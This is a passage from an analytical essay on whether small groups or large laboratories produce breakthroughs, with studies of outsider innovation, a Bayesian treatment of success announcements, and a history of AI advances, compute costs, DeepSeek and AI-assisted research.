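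Outsiders may also stay away from fields that have a dominant figure. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar specialities whose leading scientists were still alive. After the deaths, papers by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The increase was greatest among the most-cited papers, at about 38% for the top 1%.

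Most of the additional authors had done little or no work in the speciality before, though few were new to science. The dead scientists don't seem to have kept them out deliberately, because only three of the 452 sat on government funding panels in their last five years, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. If so, past successes understate what outsiders could have done if more had tried.

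However, the newcomers worked on mainstream questions in their new fields using ideas from elsewhere, and scored no higher for radical disruption. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where research is so expensive that a few large teams dominate. Training frontier AI models is similar in this respect.

### The share of breakthroughs and the chance of making one

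Most of these studies measure the share of breakthroughs that came from outsiders. Someone deciding whether to believe or fund a particular group needs to know its chance of success, which can be tiny even when the share is large.

The InnoCentive contests show the difference. Outsiders solved almost 30% of the problems, but only 59 people won anything.

| Group of outsiders | Number of people | Proportion who won |
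|---|---|---|
| Submitted a solution | 993 | 5.9% |
| Downloaded a problem | 14,659 | 0.4% |
| Belonged to the website's network | Up to 80,000 | About 0.07% |

Chandy and Tellis's figures show a similar gap between companies. Large firms never made up more than 0.25% of American manufacturers in the census figures they used. Before the war, large firms introduced only 17% of the radical products. Yet if 0.25% of firms produced 17% of the products and the other 99.75% produced 83%, each large firm was about

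(17 / 0.25) / (83 / 99.75) ≈ 82 times

as likely as a smaller one to introduce such a product. After the war the ratio was over 1,000. These ratios exaggerate the disadvantage of small firms that were trying, since most small manufacturers had no plans to invent a new camera or copier. But they show that small firms can make most of the breakthroughs while nearly every small firm makes none.

### What an announcement is worth

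Suppose 200 small groups are trying to make a particular breakthrough, and there is a 30% chance that one of them will make it before any established organisation does. If the groups are equally good, each has a 0.15% chance (30% / 200) of making it first.

One of the groups now announces that it has succeeded. Suppose that a group that really has succeeded would announce it 90% of the time, and that a group that hasn't would announce it anyway 5% of the time, through error, optimism or dishonesty. The chance that the announcement is true is

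(0.0015 × 0.9) / (0.0015 × 0.9 + 0.9985 × 0.05) ≈ 2.6%.

The announcement makes success about 18 times as likely, but the announcement is still probably false, because we should expect about ten false announcements among the 200 groups and, on average, only 0.27 true ones.

The inputs are invented, so it is worth seeing how much each one matters.

| Change to the example | Chance that the announcement is true |
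|---|---|
| No change | 2.6% |
| A successful group always announces it | 2.9% |
| There are 100 groups instead of 200 | 5.1% |
| One of the 200 groups is certain to succeed | 8.3% |
| Only 1% of unsuccessful groups announce a success | 11.9% |
| 20% of unsuccessful groups announce a success | 0.7% |

The chance that an announcement is true depends most on the rate of false announcements, which could plausibly be anywhere from very low to quite high. Halving the number of groups would raise that chance as much as halving the rate would, but we can estimate how many groups there are. Confidence in outsiders as a whole matters little, since even someone certain that one of the 200 will succeed should give a single announcement only an 8% chance of being true.

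Independent testing can help much more. Suppose a real breakthrough passes an outside test 95% of the time and a false one passes 2% of the time. If the group in the original example passes, the chance that it has succeeded rises from 2.6% to about 56%. Passing a second test of the same quality raises it to about 98%, provided the two tests don't share a weakness. If the group has tuned its system to the type of puzzle that both tests use, the second result adds very little.

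The same reasoning applies to Integral AI's announcement of an "AGI-capable" model. Its true chance could be higher or lower than 2.6%, depending on what else we know about the company.

### The outsiders nobody recorded

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton expected the answer to come from astronomy, but John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with an accurate clock. The prize attracted a great many other proposals, and almost nobody remembers the people who made them.

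This is survivorship bias, in which we see only the successes because the failures have disappeared. Leaving out failed attempts doesn't change the share of breakthroughs made by outsiders, because that calculation includes only successes. But without the failures, we can't calculate an outsider's chance of success. *The Sources of Invention* started with inventions that had worked, and Chandy and Tellis started with products that people were still buying in 1994, so neither can show how many outsiders tried and failed.

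Chandy and Tellis point out that people notice when a newcomer displaces a dominant firm more than when the dominant firm keeps its position. Anyone who estimates newcomers' share of breakthroughs from famous stories will therefore probably overestimate it. To avoid this, Chandy and Tellis chose their products by a fixed rule.

Large organisations have forgotten failures too. A company can cancel a research project without telling anyone, while a start-up that fails at least leaves a company registration. To compare the chances of success fairly, a researcher would need to list projects in both kinds of organisation when they began, before anyone knew which would succeed.

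## Where the advances in AI came from

University researchers came up with most of the early ideas behind today's AI systems, but Google or OpenAI was usually the first to use them on a large scale. The share of breakthroughs that came from outside the large laboratories therefore depends on whether we credit the people who had an idea or the organisation that turned it into a product. Since 2017, company researchers have also come up with most of the new ideas.

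### Twelve advances

The table lists twelve advances that are part of today's leading systems or led directly to something that is. It credits whoever first showed convincingly that a technique worked. Often someone else had described the technique earlier, so the last column gives rival claims. Another author would probably choose a slightly different twelve.

| Advance | First convincing demonstration | People and equipment | First large-scale user | Rival claims |
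|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each parameter of a network | Universities in San Diego and Pittsburgh, 1986 | 3 people | Bell Labs, to read handwriting | Seppo Linnainmaa, 1970; Paul Werbos, 1974 |
| Mixture of experts, in which only part of a network works on each input | MIT and Toronto, 1991 | 4 people | Google | Google's 2017 version is closer to current models |
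| LSTM, a network that reads text in order and keeps a memory of it | Munich and a Swiss institute, 1997 | 2 people | Google | Few |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition network | Toronto, 2012 | 3 people, 2 gaming GPUs | Google | A Swiss group won smaller contests in 2011 |
| Attention, which lets a network weigh the relevance of each word | Montreal, 2014 | 3 people | Google | Some earlier networks did something similar |
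| Diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in steps | Stanford and Berkeley, 2015 | 4 people | OpenAI, and start-ups such as Midjourney | The same universities made it competitive in 2019–20 |
| The transformer | Google, 2017 | 8 people, 8 GPUs | OpenAI | Few |
| Training from human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | 6 people | OpenAI | University of Texas researchers, on simpler systems |
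| Large-scale pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text | OpenAI, 2018 | 4 people, 8 GPUs | OpenAI | Google, 2015; two other groups, early 2018 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its steps | Google, 2022 | 9 people, a model with 540 billion parameters | Google and OpenAI | Users of GPT-3, 2020 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | Stanford, 2022 | 5 people, about 8 GPUs | Most large laboratories | Google published a related method in 2021 |
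| Reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards correct answers | OpenAI, 2024 | Undisclosed | OpenAI | Stanford and Google, 2022 |

Of the twelve advances, universities gave the first convincing demonstration of all six from before 2017 but only one of the six since. The best examples of advances by small groups are OpenAI's work on pretraining and its share of the work on human feedback, both done while OpenAI was still small. DeepMind, its partner on human feedback, already belonged to Google. No other start-up was the first to convincingly demonstrate any of the twelve.

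Most of the academics were AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, co-wrote the papers behind three of the first four advances and spent most of his career as a professor. Neural networks were unfashionable for much of that time, and a university post let him keep working on ideas that companies had little reason to fund.

Like *The Sources of Invention*, the list leaves out failures. It may also undercount recent contributions from small groups, because a new idea takes time to reach the leading systems.

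### AlexNet

The 2012 ImageNet competition asked entrants to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. Most computer-vision groups chose which features their programs measured, such as edges and textures, and trained a fairly simple classifier on the measurements. Hinton and two of his students at Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters that learned its own features. The right category was missing from AlexNet's first five guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

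Established groups could have done the same. The images were public, and Bell Labs had built networks of this type in 1989. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in five or six days on two GPUs sold for video games. Google had far more computing power, and in June 2012 it announced a neural network that had learned to recognise cats from YouTube images using 16,000 processor cores. The Toronto team stood out for its confidence that a large network of an old type would beat features designed by experts, and for Krizhevsky's skill at programming GPUs. After AlexNet, the experts' knowledge of how to design features lost most of its value.

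The three outsiders founded a company with no products, and Google bought it in March 2013, reportedly for $44 million. A start-up's founder won the 2013 competition, and Google won it in 2014. Large companies had failed to see what a known method could do, but they caught up in less than two years.

### The transformer

Google had the idea for the transformer first but was slow to build the kind of product that made it famous. Earlier language networks such as LSTMs had to finish processing each word before starting the next. For each word, a transformer calculates how relevant every other word is and combines information from those words in proportion to their relevance. During training, a computer can do this for all the words at once, which suits GPUs because they make thousands of calculations in parallel.

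Google published the transformer design in June 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. A year later OpenAI used it in the first GPT model, which learned by predicting the next word in thousands of books. Training took a month on eight of OpenAI's roughly 600 GPUs. Google could easily have afforded the same experiment, and its researchers had already used a similar version of the transformer to write Wikipedia-style articles.

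Google used the transformer, which it had invented, to build BERT, a model that analyses text. It released BERT four months after GPT and began using it in its search engine in 2019. In 2021 it announced a chatbot called LaMDA but kept it from the general public. OpenAI continued to enlarge its models that write text and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google opened a competing chatbot to the public in March 2023. A plausible reason for the delay is that a chatbot could damage Google's reputation by inventing facts, or answer well enough to draw visitors away from its search advertising, a business OpenAI didn't have to protect.

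OpenAI had to grow to take full advantage of the transformer. GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, almost 8,000 times as many as all the experiments in Google's transformer paper combined. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI was a small group when it saw the opportunity early on, but it was turning into a large laboratory by the time it had a product that millions of people wanted.

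### Who builds notable models

Epoch AI keeps a database of notable AI models, which it selects by hand using criteria such as an advance on the state of the art, historical importance or many citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses this database to compare industry with academia.

| Origin of notable models, 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 87 | 91.6% |
| Industry and academia together | 5 | 5.3% |
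| Other | 2 | 2.1% |
| Academia alone | 1 | 1.1% |

Earlier editions of the index reported that academia released most of the important models until 2014. They counted 32 models from industry and 3 from academia for 2022, 51 and 15 for 2023, and put industry's share for 2024 at nearly 90%. Epoch AI keeps adding old models to the database, so figures from different editions aren't strictly comparable, but they show a clear long-term shift from academia to industry.

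"Industry" also includes young companies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the notable models of 2025, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released four, one more than Meta.

In these figures, a model counts toward the organization that trained it, even if the ideas came from elsewhere. For example, Stanford gets no credit when a company's model uses FlashAttention, which Stanford researchers helped develop. Counting ideas is therefore a better way to measure who invents things, and it gives universities a larger share.

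### How much computing power a new idea needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traces 36 innovations used to pretrain two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, back to the papers that introduced them. Academics introduced seven (19%), though the true share may be a little higher because companies tend to cite their own work. Companies, not all of them large, introduced the other 29. For example, Zhuiyi, a little-known company in Shenzhen, introduced the method that most language models now use to keep track of word order.

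Barnett also estimated how many operations each paper's experiments took. The transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹, on one machine with eight GPUs. An H100, a more recent AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Working at 40% of that speed, a single one could repeat every experiment in the paper in

(4 × 10¹⁹) / (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. Researchers could have developed roughly half of the 36 innovations with no more operations than it took to train GPT-2, and roughly half with no more hardware than eight H100s.

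New ideas are becoming more expensive, however. The number of operations needed to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number a dollar buys has grown only 1.3-fold, so the cost has nearly doubled annually. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took over 1,000 times as many operations as the transformer. Among the innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the median was about 4 × 10²⁰ for academics and 10²² for companies, though more of the companies' innovations are recent.

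All these figures underestimate what research costs, because they leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models. They also exclude anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret.

Those later tests matter because some ideas work much better at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computing power various methods save. If a new method needs only a tenth as many operations as an old one to reach the same performance, its gain is 10. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's gain was 7.9 at one level of performance and 29 at a higher one. They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly what notable models used in 2023:

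- replacing LSTMs with transformers: 352
- the "Chinchilla" rule, DeepMind's 2022 finding about how to divide computing power between a larger model and more text: 3.7
- all the other improvements they included: 2.6

These multiply to a total gain of about 3,400 times, compared with only about 20 times at 10¹⁶ operations. Better methods have therefore helped large developers far more than small ones.

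Advances in AI can also be hard to recognise without a large computer. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts has a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. A small group that tested it would see a 10% improvement and might reasonably move on. Chain-of-thought prompting is a real example. It helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and users of GPT-3 could notice it early because OpenAI had already paid for a model that size.

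The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, had found little sign that better methods changed how quickly models improve with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains favoured large models, but suggests that this was instead because developers expected to have more computing power each year and looked for methods that would use it. If so, nobody has searched very hard for methods that work best at small scale, and a small group might find some.

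Small developers have also gained a good deal from better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model designs and publicly downloadable text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better designs a 3.7-fold gain, or about 44-fold together. Gundlach and colleagues had put the gain from data at threefold or less. Patel and Han scored their models on fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, so their results may not carry over to harder work.

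Barnett mostly agrees with Gundlach and colleagues about what happened, since an idea can take little computing power to invent and a lot to exploit. But Barnett expects that even strict limits on computing power wouldn't dramatically slow the discovery of better methods, while Gundlach and colleagues think they might slow progress substantially. One reason for the disagreement is that Barnett counts every innovation equally, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, to only two, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Barnett estimates that the work behind the Chinchilla rule took about 2,600 times as many operations as the transformer paper, so we can't conclude that the most valuable ideas take little computing power to discover.

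### Better methods or more computing power?

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better methods accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do, but that computing power was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer.

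Kaplan's two statements are compatible if researchers use much of their computing power for experiments. In that case, a company can improve its models quickly without making each final training run much larger, but only by testing a great many ideas first.

His first statement is harder to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues, who suspect that much of the apparent progress in methods came from growing scale. But their study ends in 2023 and leaves out training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, which has since become much more important. Scale also changes less over short periods. In Davidson's invented example, tripling the number of operations would raise the gain from a mixture of experts by only about 13%. Growth in computing power could therefore explain much of the gains over a decade but little of those in a single year.

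Kaplan has better information than outsiders about Anthropic's models, but nobody else can check most of it. His statement also leaves room for exceptions because he said "most". Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the statement would be consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) makes a guess similar to Kaplan's, that better methods account for 60% to 80% of progress.

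### DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek seemed to show that a small group could match the largest laboratories. Its model R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, while OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%. News reports often said that DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million.

That figure covers a single training run of DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the run at 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at the $2 hourly rent that DeepSeek assumed. The $5.6 million leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. Barnett's estimates of the computation used for five innovations that DeepSeek developed or tested itself add up to 5.4 × 10²³ operations, about a sixth of what the final run took, and they include only published experiments. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had already bought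 around 10,000 advanced GPUs, and the report on V3 lists roughly 200 contributors. DeepSeek was much smaller than OpenAI or Google, but it could afford to train models near the frontier, so it was closer to a large laboratory than to a company like Sapient.

Many of DeepSeek's own ideas made models cheaper to train and run. One compressed the data a model stores about earlier text, so the model needed less memory. Another split the experts in a mixture-of-experts model into many smaller ones, so V3 used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

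The idea of a reasoning model came from OpenAI, which had released a preview of o1 four months before DeepSeek's R1 without explaining how it trained the model. DeepSeek worked out a method and published it. The company gave a model problems whose answers a computer could check, rewarded correct answers, and let the model develop its own way of reasoning. In one experiment, this training alone raised the model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71%.

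DeepSeek nearly caught up with the larger laboratories and then fell behind again. OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1, and it scored 87.3% at its highest setting. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed that score in March. R1 was still one of the best models that anyone could download.

Followers like DeepSeek benefit because matching an existing model takes less computation every year, but estimates of how much less vary widely. The last column shows how many operations it would take, a year later, to match a model that took 10²⁶ operations.

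| Source | Annual fall in the operations needed | Operations needed a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, on 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 16- to 60-fold | 1.7 to 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. MIRI estimates that a company of DeepSeek's size could match such a model after about a year, while the slowest estimate is about three years. MIRI looked at the model that used the least compute to reach each level of ability, so its figure describes the most efficient followers. None of these estimates shows that a follower could reach a new level first.

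### Who gains when AI does the research?

AI that can do research might give small groups skilled labour they couldn't otherwise afford. *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's AI agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power, which many start-ups could afford. But people chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

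Large laboratories also use AI for research, and they have better models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models in late 2026 and the one from November was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do.

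A simple equation helps to weigh cheap labour against scarce computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. Suppose that a small group has 1% of a large laboratory's labour and 0.1% of its computing power.

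| Situation | Group's rate of progress, compared with the laboratory's |
|---|---|
| AI multiplies the labour of both equally | 0.35% |
| Public models multiply the group's labour by 4, and unreleased models multiply the laboratory's by 12 | 0.19% |
| Cheap AI gives the group as much labour as the laboratory | 4.5% |

The inputs are invented, but the last row shows why cheap labour isn't enough. With as many capable researchers as the laboratory, the group would still progress less than a twentieth as fast, because most of its researchers would be waiting to run experiments. AI researchers also need computing power to run, so the last row is optimistic. The equation describes steady improvement, but it is little help in estimating the chance that a small group will have one exceptional idea.

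Tadepalli argues that a laboratory whose researchers become more productive also has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Accounting for this would reduce AI's share of the recent acceleration at Anthropic from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half. The extra computing power would also widen the gap between large laboratories and small groups, most of which couldn't afford to buy more.

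Small groups may still have an advantage in choosing unusual problems. Anthropic writes that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, finding what breaks and fixing it. AI already does much of that routine work. It is less good at deciding what is worth trying, but it is improving. Anthropic collected 129 occasions on which its researchers had made a poor choice about what to do next, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another model, which knew how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately selected poor human choices, the trend is more informative than the percentages.

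Outsiders also have less published research to build on. OpenAI could use the transformer because Google had published it. Anthropic, by contrast, removed details that might have helped its competitors from METR's report. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. A small group can still rent computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, though their share may grow considerably within a few years.
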